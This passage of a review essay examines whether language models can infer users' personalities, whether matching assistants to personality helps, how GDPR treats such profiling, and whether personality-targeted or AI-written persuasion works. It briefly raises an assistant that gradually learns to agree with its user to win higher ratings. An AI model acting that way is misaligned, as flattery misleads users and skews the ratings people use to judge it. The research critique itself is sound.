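
Newer models have not been clearly better at this task. The two papers by Zhu and colleagues can be roughly compared because they use the same interviews. When prompted to rate the Big Five, GPT-4.1 mini reached a best correlation of .25 in the 2025 paper, while GPT-5 mini reached only .158 in the 2026 paper, though the prompts differed slightly. For extraversion, GPT-5 mini's correlation was −.092. Inconsistency between runs doesn't explain the weak results, at least for the older models. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4o mini's trait ratings were mostly wrong even though they agreed almost perfectly from one run to the next.

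Training helped far more than using a newer model, although possible leakage makes the size of the gain uncertain. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that prompting without training gave the worst results, and that agreement with self-report improved as researchers adapted the models more closely to the task.

The strongest evidence in favour of such software comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). They prompted seven commercial language models to rate people's personalities from recordings of them saying whatever was on their minds or from daily video diaries. The ratings agreed with self-report about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings do in other research, or better. They also predicted daily behaviour and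 mental health, and averaging the ratings from all seven models worked best.

The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* describes a study of just over 160 people. The study did not itself compare the models with friends or family, although the article opens by claiming that AI may understand people better than those closest to them do. The recordings were far more personal than most chatbot conversations. Someone who talks freely about her day for a week reveals more than someone who asks how to format a table, and this difference in what people said probably explains more of the difference between the studies than the choice of model does.

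*Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Mainz University, describes an experiment in which ten people and six chatbots judged personality from written self-descriptions. Both groups could draw conclusions about the writers, but the chatbots tended to rate human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than the human judges did. A correlation would not reveal an error like this, because adding one point to everyone's score leaves their order unchanged. But a product with a fixed cut-off might label nearly all its users "highly open".

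The models in these studies are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which might detect cues that the older ones missed. But a better model can't recover information that isn't in the text. If an accountant has only asked about tax law, even the most capable model can't reliably infer how sociable she is.

### What 5% of the variance means for one user

Suppose software can predict 5% of the variance in a trait, as one meta-analysis estimated. The correlation is then √.05, or about .22, the same as GPT-4o's best result for extraversion in the Facebook study. A developer splits users at the median and labels them "introverted" or "extraverted". The formula used earlier for retest results gives the chance that the predicted label matches the questionnaire:

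1/2 + arcsin(.22)/π ≈ .57

The software assigns the right label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so about 43 users in every hundred get the wrong one. If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit is equivalent to helping about 14 users in a hundred and harming none.

The same calculation makes the other results easier to compare.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with self-report | Right side of the median |
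|---|---|---|
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | .117 | 54% |
| The 5% example | .22 | 57% |
| Chatbot that draws out personality | .443 | 65% |
| Interview by Fan and colleagues | .48 | 66% |
| Best trait in the better run of Zhu and colleagues | .718 | 75% |

The more labels a profile contains, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If software guesses whether users are above or below the median on five independent traits, with 57% accuracy on each, it gets all five right for about 6% of users, compared with 3% by chance. Labelling only the clearest cases improves accuracy modestly. At a correlation of .22, someone whose predicted extraversion is higher than that of 98% of users has only about a 67% chance of scoring above the median on the questionnaire.

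### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests, behaviour or performance at work. Estimating a user's extraversion from their messages fits this definition. The estimate is itself personal data, even if it is wrong, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts.

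Companies must therefore have a legal basis for making the estimate, and must keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The accountant can ask to see it and have errors corrected. If a company builds a profile of her from sources other than her, as a sales tool does, it must generally tell her within a month. She can stop profiling for direct marketing by objecting to it, but only if she knows the profile exists.

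What counts as an error is less clear. European regulators' guidance on profiling gives the example of a medical system that classes a patient as at high risk of heart disease. That classification isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never develops it, because it only states a probability. By the same reasoning, "57% likely to be extraverted" could be accurate for an introvert, while the label "extraverted" would be wrong. A developer who leaves out the probability may therefore weaken the company's legal position as well as the advice. The accountant would still have to show that the label was wrong, which is harder for a personality trait than for a misspelt address. Legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, whom Zaman and Garimella cite, argue that privacy law pays too little attention to inferred data.

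The GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only in limited circumstances. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An employer that automatically rejected candidates because of an inferred DISC style could well fall under the same rule. Career advice from a chatbot probably doesn't, because the user makes the decision.

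The GDPR sets no minimum accuracy for a personality estimate. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but don't bind companies on their own, calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to correct inaccuracies and reduce the risk of errors. A regulator or a court would have to decide whether being right 57% of the time was good enough for a particular use.

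## Experiments on matching an assistant to its user's personality

Personality matching usually means making an assistant resemble its user, so that an extravert gets a chatty assistant and an introvert a reserved one. Supporters expect people to like and trust such an assistant more, and to work better with it.

The idea of matching an assistant to its user comes from research on human attraction. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Donn Byrne showed people a stranger's answers to an attitude questionnaire and asked how much they liked the stranger. People preferred strangers who agreed with them, which psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. Byrne varied attitudes, not personality, so his results are only indirect evidence that users would prefer an assistant that matches their sociability.

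Around 2000, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee extended the idea to machines and found that extraverts preferred an extraverted computer voice. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) reviews this and later work, which has had mixed results. Personality made less difference in text than in speech. In one study, users preferred an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. This fits the rival idea of complementarity, that people get on best with someone who supplies what they lack, such as a talkative partner for a quiet person. A trial of a text-based health assistant found no significant benefit from matching Big Five profiles, while a trial of an advice chatbot found a benefit mainly for extraversion.

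### The test that matching needs

A test of matching must show whether the best assistant depends on the user. Let U be the user's extraversion, and let A be 1 for an extraverted assistant and 0 for an introverted one. A simple model of the user's rating is

rating = a + bU + cA + dUA

Here c is the extraverted assistant's advantage with a user whose extraversion score is zero, and d, the interaction, is how much that advantage grows with each extra point. Similarity-attraction predicts a positive d, and complementarity predicts a negative one. If d is zero, the same assistant is best for everyone.

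Even a positive d justifies matching only if each group prefers the assistant that matches its own personality. If extraverts prefer the extraverted assistant by a full point and introverts prefer it by half a point, d is positive, but everybody should get the extraverted assistant.

### Early chatbots that used MBTI types

In *Towards Personality-Aware Chatbots* (2022), Fernau, Hillmann and colleagues built a job-recommendation chatbot with four scripted personalities, one for each combination of two MBTI letters (E or I, T or F). After answering 12 questions from a free personality type test, 266 people chatted with two versions, one that matched both of their letters and one that reversed both. They rated the matched version higher for satisfaction, naturalness, trustworthiness and appropriateness, and were more willing to recommend it. The differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.28 standard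 deviations.

Some of this benefit did not come from matching. Introverts made up 62% of the users, and users overall preferred the introverted chatbot, perhaps because its formal style suited a conversation about jobs. For most users, then, the more popular chatbot was also the matched one. If both groups preferred the introverted chatbot by the same margin, m, the matched chatbot would still score higher on average by (.62 − .38)m, or .24m. For appropriateness, m was 0.90 points, which accounts for 0.22 of the observed 0.50-point gap. For trustworthiness, m was 0.46 points, which accounts for 0.11 of the 0.14-point gap.

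The rest of the benefit may be real, but the trial had no neutral version of the assistant, so the gap could just as easily come from a clashing style doing harm as from a matching style helping. Fernau and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone got better job recommendations, which is what the bored accountant would care about.

*Designing a Language-Model-Based Chatbot that Considers User’s Personality Profile and Emotions* (Nasiri and Fulda, 2024) describes a chatbot that adapts to the MBTI type of people who care for relatives with dementia. The chatbot asks yes-or-no questions during the conversation to find the user's type, then adds a stock description of that type to its memory. Of 24 testers, mostly college students, 70% thought its responses suited their personality better than those of a plain version. But the plain version also lacked emotion detection and a memory for facts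 about the user, and a chatbot that remembers what people have told it could easily seem to understand their personality. The study also didn't test a chatbot that had been given the wrong type for its user.

### Shared opinions and shared personality

The clearest test of similarity-attraction, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), separates personality from opinion. The researchers recruited 1,000 people in the UK, measured their extraversion with a standard questionnaire and asked for their views on one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. Each person then discussed the topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers instructed the model to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal, choosing both at random.

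People who shared the assistant's opinion rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm, satisfying and persuasive, but people who shared its personality did not. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted assistant about equally, but introverts gave the introverted assistant lower ratings than extraverts did for competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction.

The table shows the average trust that the published regression results imply, on a scale from 1 to 5. The users in it score one point from the middle of scales that run from −2 to 2.

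| User | Assistant like the user | Assistant unlike the user |
|---|---|---|
| Introvert | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| Extravert | 3.39 | 3.56 |
| Supporter of the proposal | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Opponent of the proposal | 3.67 | 3.08 |

Agreement added about half a point of trust. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's reduced trust by about 0.3 points for introverts and 0.2 for extraverts, the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts. The personality effect is weak, though, with the user's and assistant's extraversion together explaining about 1% of the variation in trust. The standardised effect of matching on competence was −.06, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Matching had no detectable effect on how far people changed their minds.

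Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a conversation going with a reserved assistant, which would fit complementarity. They also suggest that people may have grown used to outgoing assistants. The instructions given to the model may be part of the explanation too. When the researchers gave the model a personality questionnaire, the extraverted version also scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism. The introverted assistant may therefore have been less pleasant as well as quieter, and users rated it 0.39 points less warm. A fairer test would use a reserved assistant that was as warm as the outgoing one.

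The opinion result suggests that satisfaction ratings can mislead. A personalised assistant that gradually learns to agree with the accountant could get higher ratings than a standard one, and its developer might wrongly attribute the difference to the personality profile.

### Pairings that changed the quality of work

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, measured the quality of people's work as well as their opinions. In October 2024 they paired 1,258 Americans with GPT-4o to make display ads for a think tank's year-end report. Each person worked with the AI for 40 minutes in a shared workspace, where both could chat and edit the text and images. Ju and Aral randomly set the AI high or low on each Big Five trait separately, and measured the participants' own traits with a ten-question test. Another 1,168 people then rated the 7,266 finished ads.

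Ju and Aral tested all 25 pairings of five user traits with five AI traits for each outcome. At the usual 5% threshold, 25 tests produce about one false positive on average even if no pairing has an effect. They therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The table lists the pairings that remained significant after this correction for at least one of three ratings: text quality, image quality and likelihood of clicking.

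| User high in | Better ads with an AI high in | Worse ads with an AI high in |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness, openness | Agreeableness |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
| Agreeableness | None | Extraversion, openness |
| Neuroticism | None | Conscientiousness |

Similarity-attraction predicts a benefit whenever user and AI are both high in the same trait, but of the five such pairings, only those for conscientiousness and extraversion showed one. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are both too coarse to explain the pattern, and they acknowledge that nobody could have fully predicted it. The table's results can also conflict for the same user. If the accountant is both extraverted and conscientious, a conscientious AI suits her conscientiousness but not her extraversion.

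The three largest effects on overall quality were all harmful: extraverted people with a conscientious AI (0.39 standard deviations), conscientious people with an agreeable AI (0.29) and neurotic people with a conscientious AI (0.26). Each figure compares someone with the lowest possible score on the trait to someone with the highest, so the differences between most users are smaller. Two people a quarter of the extraversion scale apart would differ by only about 0.10 standard deviations in how a conscientious AI affected their ads. Chat logs show that in all three pairings the AI questioned people slightly less and took direction slightly more, so the harm may have come from some users getting less pushback than they needed.

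There are two reasons to want a replication. First, the instructions barely changed the AI's writing, with measures of its language differing by only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations between the high and low versions of each trait. It would be surprising if such a small difference had larger effects on the ads, unless the AI's personality showed more in its editing than in its chat. Second, the analysis treats each rating as a separate observation, although each participant made about six ads and each ad had at least three ratings. Unless the researchers adjusted for this overlap, the results are less certain than they appear.

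Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the ads on X. Ads whose text raters had scored one standard deviation higher had a 7.0% higher click-through rate. Multiplying 7.0% by 0.39, they estimate that the largest pairing effect corresponds to a difference of about 2.7% in click-through rate. This is a reasonable illustration of scale, but it combines two estimates and isn't a direct measurement of pairing's effect on clicks.

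MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), a press release, calls the study the first real evidence that AI personalisation can improve business performance. However, the researchers assigned the AIs at random rather than choosing them to suit each user. The results identified pairings that might help, and the next step would be to match new users accordingly and compare their ads with those made using the best single assistant for everyone. On average, an extraverted AI improved the text and a conscientious one made it worse, so giving everyone an extraverted, less conscientious AI might work nearly as well as matching. Ju and Aral disclose that they co-founded Pairium, a company that provides AI personalisation services.

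### A travel planner and exercise messages

Rahman and Desai asked 150 Americans to plan a day in New York with a travel assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant had three versions, which expressed all Big Five traits at a low, medium or high level, with emotional stability replacing neuroticism. Users rated the medium version above the low version on all six measures, including trust and enjoyment. They also rated it as more intelligent and likeable than the high version, which one user compared to "a teenage cheerleader".

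The researchers also gave each user an alignment score from 0 to 1 for how close the user's five traits were to the assistant's. Better-aligned users gave higher ratings, with correlations of .23 to .30. Much of this comes from the formula. Traits run from 1 to 5, so the medium assistant, which scores 3 on everything, is at most 2 points from any user on any trait. The largest possible distance across all five traits is √(5 × 2²), or √20. The formula divides each distance by the largest one possible with any assistant, √(5 × 4²), or √80. The lowest alignment anyone can have with the medium assistant is therefore

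1 − √20/√80 = .5

Alignment can fall to zero with the low or high version, so users of the medium version, the most popular one, were bound to look well aligned. The median alignment score was about .72 with the medium version, .54 with the high one and .30 with the low one. After Rahman and Desai controlled for version, alignment explained at most another 2.5% of the variation in ratings, and that result, for trust, was borderline. They still recommend adapting the assistant to the user, but their data mostly support a moderate manner for everybody.

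The medium version was the most popular but wasn't noticeably more effective. Of the 50 people in each group, 41 finished every planning step in time with the medium version, compared with 44 with the low version and 45 with the high one.

Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, ran a test closer to how a stored profile works. They gave the model the user's Big Five scores in the prompt, rather than a personality of its own, and did not specify how it should adapt. Ninety people recalled five moments from the past week and rated messages encouraging them to be active at those moments. GPT-4o wrote the messages using four methods, each with and without the scores.

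Every participant rated both kinds of message, so differences in how generously people rate could not bias the comparison. Adding the scores had no detectable effect on any of the 17 outcomes, including how personally relevant a message seemed. The more elaborate methods, such as further training on earlier users' feedback, did no better than a simple prompt.

Hofer and colleagues give more weight to a different result, that people who received a larger share of personality-based messages gave better ratings on 14 of the 17 outcomes. They tentatively suggest that rapport builds up over repeated contact. But they didn't assign these shares at random. The shares varied from 40% to 57% because the model could send or withhold each message. With about 26 messages per person, the extremes differ by only four or five messages. So few messages, with no detectable effect individually, seem unlikely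 to have improved people's opinion of the whole set. An unmeasured difference between the people or their situations seems a more likely cause, although the differences that the researchers checked correlated only weakly with the shares.

### Liking, performance and wellbeing

The trials conflict less than they appear to. Eder and colleagues varied only extraversion, so they tested one of the 25 pairings in Ju and Aral's advertising study, extraverted users with an extraverted AI. They also measured opinions of the assistant, whereas Ju and Aral found effects in other people's ratings of the finished work. When Ju and Aral asked participants about teamwork, none of the 25 pairings had a significant effect after correction. Pairing may therefore change what people produce without changing how they feel about the collaboration, so a developer can't rely on user ratings to find the best pairing.

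The two studies disagree somewhat about extraversion. In Ju and Aral's study, extraverts wrote better text with an extraverted AI, but in the debate study they trusted an extraverted AI slightly less than an introverted one. The difference in tasks may explain this. In a five-minute debate, a quiet assistant leaves the user to do more of the talking, which extraverts may not mind, while in a shared workspace an outgoing AI can contribute ideas and edits. The instructions also differed. Ju and Aral set each trait independently, so their extraverted AI was no more likely than the introverted one to be told to be agreeable, whereas in the debate study the traits changed together. The studies also used different models, and Ju and Aral expect the size of each effect to depend on the model, so a developer who adopted their pairings would probably have to retest them with each new model.

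*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) gives matching some support. It compares two search assistants, one with a style linked to extraversion and the other with a style linked to conscientiousness. Users tended to prefer the assistant whose style fitted their own balance of the two traits, most clearly when it came to trusting it and delegating work to it. This is consistent with the poor results of extraverts who worked with a conscientious AI. But greater willingness to delegate helps only if the assistant does the job well, and an accountant who trusts a matched assistant more may check its figures less.

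There is almost no evidence on wellbeing. Ju and Aral didn't measure it, and the debates and travel planning were over within minutes. In Nasiri and Fulda's test, 62% of people said the personality-based chatbot left them with more positive emotions, against 25% for the plain one. But the share of anger in the conversations was also higher with the personality-based version, at 8.5% compared with 5%. The researchers think this was because people were opening up about their problems. That is possible, but a test on 24 people, few of them likely to be caregivers, can't show whether it's true.

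### Personality labels compared with asking

None of the trials reviewed here compares matching by personality label with asking users what style they want, or with assigning labels at random. The trial of the MBTI job chatbot comes closest to a random-label test, but it compares a chatbot matched to the user's type with one matched to the opposite type. This exaggerates the benefit of matching, because a company without labels would normally give everyone the same assistant rather than a mismatched one.

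As a rough calculation, suppose there are two types of user, and matched users rate their assistant 0.28 standard deviations higher than mismatched users, the largest gap that Fernau and colleagues found. Assigning assistants at random would match half of the users, so using perfect labels instead would raise the average rating by half the gap, or 0.14 standard deviations. If software infers the labels and gets 57% of them right, as in the earlier example, the advantage over random assignment shrinks to (.57 − .50) × 0.28, or about 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

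*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) offers some evidence on the value of asking users what they prefer. The researchers asked people whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human listener, then randomly assigned them one for a five-minute conversation. Those who got their choice reported more empathy, satisfaction and enjoyment, and a stronger wish to continue. However, the choice was between kinds of listener, not styles of assistant, and some people may just have been pleased to get what they asked for.

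A direct test would give four groups of users different assistants. One group would use a standard assistant, and the others would use one adapted to the user's own personality label, one adapted to a stranger's label, or one that followed the user's stated preferences. If people did no better with their own label than with a stranger's, the personality information would not have helped them, even if both groups were happier than the one with the standard assistant. If people did better with their own label than with a stranger's, but no better than with their stated preferences, the developer could replace the personality questionnaire with a question about the style they prefer. For career advice, the researchers would also have to follow people long enough to learn whether those who changed jobs were glad they had.

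## Experiments on personality-targeted persuasion

A personality profile that helps an assistant adapt to its users could also help a company sell to them or a political party win their votes. Psychological targeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data on about 50 million people to target political advertisements during the 2016 American election. Researchers have struggled to establish whether such targeting works.

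### Manipulation and ordinary tailoring

Gahn and Kruschinski (2026), in *Targeting and/or tailoring⁈*, distinguish targeting, which is choosing who sees an ad, from tailoring, which is adapting the ad's content to its audience. A training company that shows accountants an ad about accountancy courses does both, and few people would object.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, describe how targeting could also covertly exploit weaknesses in people's character to persuade them to act against their own interests, which is a reasonable definition of manipulation. Suppose a training company's software marks an accountant as a worrier. The company would be tailoring its message if it sent her reassurance along with the full price and refund terms, but manipulating her if it secretly used the same score to frighten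 her about automation until she paid for a course she didn't need. In a similar pair of examples from the paper, a campaign could guide neurotic people with early signs of depression towards professional help, or it could aim casino ads at people with traits common among problem gamblers.

Most experiments on persuasion measure whether a message changes what people think or do, but not whether the change was bad for them, so they don't test for manipulation. If targeting works for crossword apps, it might also work for casinos, but that would need to be tested.

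### Facebook ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence for targeting comes from three advertising campaigns that Matz and colleagues ran on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers target people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of users' Likes and scores on a 100-question Big Five test to find the Likes associated with very high or very low scores. For example, they treated people who liked *Stargate* as introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

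The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, with some ads written for extraverts and others for introverts. The second advertised a crossword app, with some ads written for people high in openness and others for people low in it. Each audience received both matching and mismatching ads. The table shows purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

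| Campaign | Audience | Matching ad | Mismatching ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer (purchases) | Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app (installs) | Low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app (installs) | High openness | 478 | 537 |

Overall, ads that matched people's personalities led to 54% more purchases and 31% more installs than mismatched ads. The study measured real actions by people who were browsing as usual, which makes it more valuable than most in this field. But the absolute effect was tiny. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases, so matching added about one purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

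Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones also makes targeting look more effective than it is. Without profiles, the retailer would have shown everyone its best ad, the introverted one. Matching beat that policy by only about 11%, and the whole gain came from the extraverted audience, where the difference between 117 and 90 purchases could be due to chance. In the crossword campaign, the low-openness ad did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so the company had no reason to match ads to personality.

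The study's summary reports "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases", but the two figures come from different campaigns. The figure for purchases comes from the beauty campaign, where matching ads to personality had no effect on clicks.

A third campaign promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who turned out to be mostly introverted. The company's usual ad promised intense action, while the tailored one began "Phew! Hard day?" and offered a way to wind down. The tailored ad got 30% more clicks and 15% more installs. But the campaign had no extraverted audience, so the calmer wording may have worked better regardless of personality. Matz and colleagues offer supplementary evidence that general appeal doesn't explain the whole difference.

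### Who saw which ad

Gordon, Johnson and Eckles (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected to this kind of evidence. A study has internal validity if the difference in results comes from what the researchers varied, which here was the wording of the ads. But advertising platforms don't assign ads to users at random. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that targeting algorithms deliver each ad to a different mix of users, optimised for that ad. If one beauty ad reached richer women than the other, purchases could differ even if the wording had no effect.

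Advertisers have limited control over who sees their ads. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) examined more than 80,000 ads from Germany's 2021 federal election and found significant differences between the audiences parties targeted and those their ads reached.

In *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that the algorithms were unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because an algorithm that showed one of the two beauty ads to richer women would make that ad seem more effective with both audiences, whereas each audience bought more after seeing the ad tailored to it. The results also held when the researchers controlled for age.

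The published counts still give two reasons for caution. In the crossword campaign, the matching ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the mismatching ad only 8,926. The two ads may have had different budgets, but assigning people at random with equal probability would have split the audience about evenly. In the beauty campaign, matching and mismatching ads had the same click rate, 0.33%, but people who clicked on a matching ad were about one and a half times as likely to buy. The wording may have attracted more serious shoppers, or the platform may have shown the matching ads to more of them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with an experiment that assigned individuals to ads at random.

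### Ads written by ChatGPT

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues avoided the delivery problem by recruiting people for online experiments. Their four studies, with seven sub-studies between them, had 1,788 participants. People took a personality test, so software did not have to infer their traits. OpenAI's models wrote the messages from prompts as short as a request for an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

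In the first experiments, people compared two iPhone ads written for opposite ends of a trait. More extraverted people tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, and more open people tended to prefer the one written for high openness, but agreeableness made no difference. Later experiments added messages about trainers, exercise and climate policy, and some tailored them to moral values or political outlook rather than personality. Of the 33 effects tested across the paper, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

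All of these outcomes were opinions, since people rated the messages or said how much they would pay but did not buy anything. The effects got weaker as the outcome got closer to behaviour. In a preregistered experiment where each person saw only one version of each message, as people usually do outside a laboratory, personality matching improved the ratings but had no significant effect on the price people said they would pay.

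The last experiment compared personalised ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, based on the person's most extreme trait. People who saw the personalised Rome ad first were willing to pay $117 more on average than those who saw the generic one first. The difference for the trainers wasn't significant. Nobody received an ad written for someone else, so the experiment can't show that the personality information caused the effect. An ad for someone low in conscientiousness may promise a more spontaneous weekend, which could appeal to conscientious people too.

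The researchers used one trait per person because ChatGPT, when given fuller profiles, appealed to each trait in turn instead of combining them. That model is now old, and those of late 2026 can probably write a more coherent ad. Still, a company that gives its assistant several personality labels for a user should check that the extra labels improve the message and don't just lengthen it.

### The average effect across studies

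Individual experiments can overestimate or underestimate the effect of targeting, so the most useful evidence is a meta-analysis. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. It was the first meta-analysis to cover inferring personality from digital footprints, tailoring messages to personality, and doing both together.

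Digital footprints, such as Likes and posts, predicted only about 5% of the variance in personality. The earlier estimate that software puts 57% of people on the correct side of the median is based on this figure. Personality-tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. When Perla and colleagues controlled for flaws in study design and evaluation, the combined effect of inferring personality and tailoring messages to it approached zero.

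Reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous the study was, and much less on the type of model or data. The newer models or richer data that a vendor advertises are therefore improvements that have mattered little so far.

The combined effect is so small because the two halves multiply. Let m be the correlation between how well a message fits someone's true personality and how they respond to it, and let r be the correlation between inferred and true personality. If the errors in the inference have nothing to do with how people respond, then

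combined effect = r × m

An optimistic value for m is .20, which Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) cite in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* as the average effect of message tailoring in a review of more than 700 experimental tests. The review covered attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. Using the earlier value of .22 for r, the combined effect is .22 × .20, or .044. If half of all people respond to a campaign, this means roughly 52% of those who get a matching message respond, compared with 48% of those who get a mismatching one. For behaviour alone, Perla and colleagues found a much smaller m, which makes the combined effect almost zero.

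Personalised advertising in general may do slightly better. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments. It found a small advantage and no sign that journals had left out unfavourable results, according to Randhawa in *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. But personalisation covers much more than matching ads to personality. An ad for evening courses near the accountant's office could be more useful to her than a national one, even if the advertiser knew nothing about her personality.

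A particular campaign could still work even though the average effect is near zero. The meta-analysis first appeared online in October 2025, so it can't cover messages from the latest models. But anyone who claims that a particular product can influence people by targeting their personality has to explain why it should work better than average, preferably with evidence from a randomised trial that measures what people do.

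### Customised messages against one good message

Political persuasion is a harder test because the alternative to a customised message is usually a strong generic one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments run in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single message customised to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change.

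All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither customisation nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message, which the researchers had expected to do worst. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points, so they could have missed only a smaller advantage. People also reported more support for candidates who shared the AI's position, but this was measured in a survey, not by votes.

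Other evidence is more favourable to customisation. Carrella and colleagues cite an experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent changed their opinion were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans, and the advantage dropped significantly without the information. But the information was about demographics rather than personality. A person's age or occupation may suggest which arguments are relevant to them, and a company can usually learn such facts more reliably than it can guess the person's neuroticism.

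Experiments therefore need to compare personality targeting with simpler ways of choosing a message, since a campaign would have little reason to infer personality if targeting by age worked equally well. *AI meets politics* (2026) makes this comparison in 15 countries, using AI-generated messages targeted by political orientation, age or personality traits. The range of countries is a strength, since most of the experiments described here used American or British participants.

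### Messages written for the wrong person

Inferred profiles are often wrong, so the effect of a wrong profile matters nearly as much as the effect of a right one. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested both. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues, some generic, some tailored to the reader's real demographic and political characteristics, and some tailored to false ones. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support for its position, compared with no message.

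| Issue | Generic | Correct profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages based on a wrong profile were on average about half as persuasive as generic ones. Messages based on a correct profile weren't significantly more persuasive than either, and tailoring to nine characteristics worked no better than tailoring to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest argument on an issue may depend little on who is reading it, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what each group believes or reduced its members to a single typical view, which could put readers off even when the profile is right.

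*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations as well as opinions. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans each read six posts from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and humans wrote the other three. Each set contained one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to someone of a different age group and the opposite sex, politics and religiosity.

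In the first experiment, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than a generic appeal, while wrongly tailored ones reduced donations. The evidence for this reduction is somewhat weak, because the overall effect of tailoring fell just short of significance when the researchers reanalysed how donors had divided their money. In the second experiment, people gave 13.7% of the bonus to posts written for them, 11.1% to generic posts and 11.0% to posts written for the wrong person. Correct tailoring therefore raised donations by about a quarter of a cent, and wrong tailoring did not reduce them.

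Wrong tailoring more clearly lowered people's opinions of the AI's posts. In the second experiment, they rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Wrong tailoring made no significant difference to the ratings of human-written posts. The AI may have followed the tailoring instruction more thoroughly than the human writers did, making its mistakes easier to notice.

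This evidence applies only partly to personality. A young, secular, left-wing woman will probably notice that a post was written for an older, religious, conservative man, but an introvert who gets a cheerful ad written for extraverts may just find it a bit loud. The false profiles in the donation experiments were about as wrong as possible, whereas personality software mostly misclassifies people near the middle of a trait, who fit neither label well. A wrong personality profile probably does less damage than a wrong demographic one, but software gets personality wrong far more often than most people misreport their age.

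Whether tailoring is worthwhile depends on how these costs and benefits add up. If a right label gains g over a generic message, a wrong one loses c, and the software is right with probability p, then

average gain = pg − (1 − p)c

If personality labels are 57% accurate, tailoring helps on average only if a wrong label does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct label does good. Donations in the second experiment would meet this condition, with a gain of 2.6 percentage points from correct tailoring and a loss of 0.1 from wrong tailoring. Ratings of the AI's posts would not, because correct tailoring did not raise them and wrong tailoring lowered them by 0.39 points. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic messages if they doubt their data, and this advice seems at least as sensible when personality is inferred.

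### Warning people about targeting

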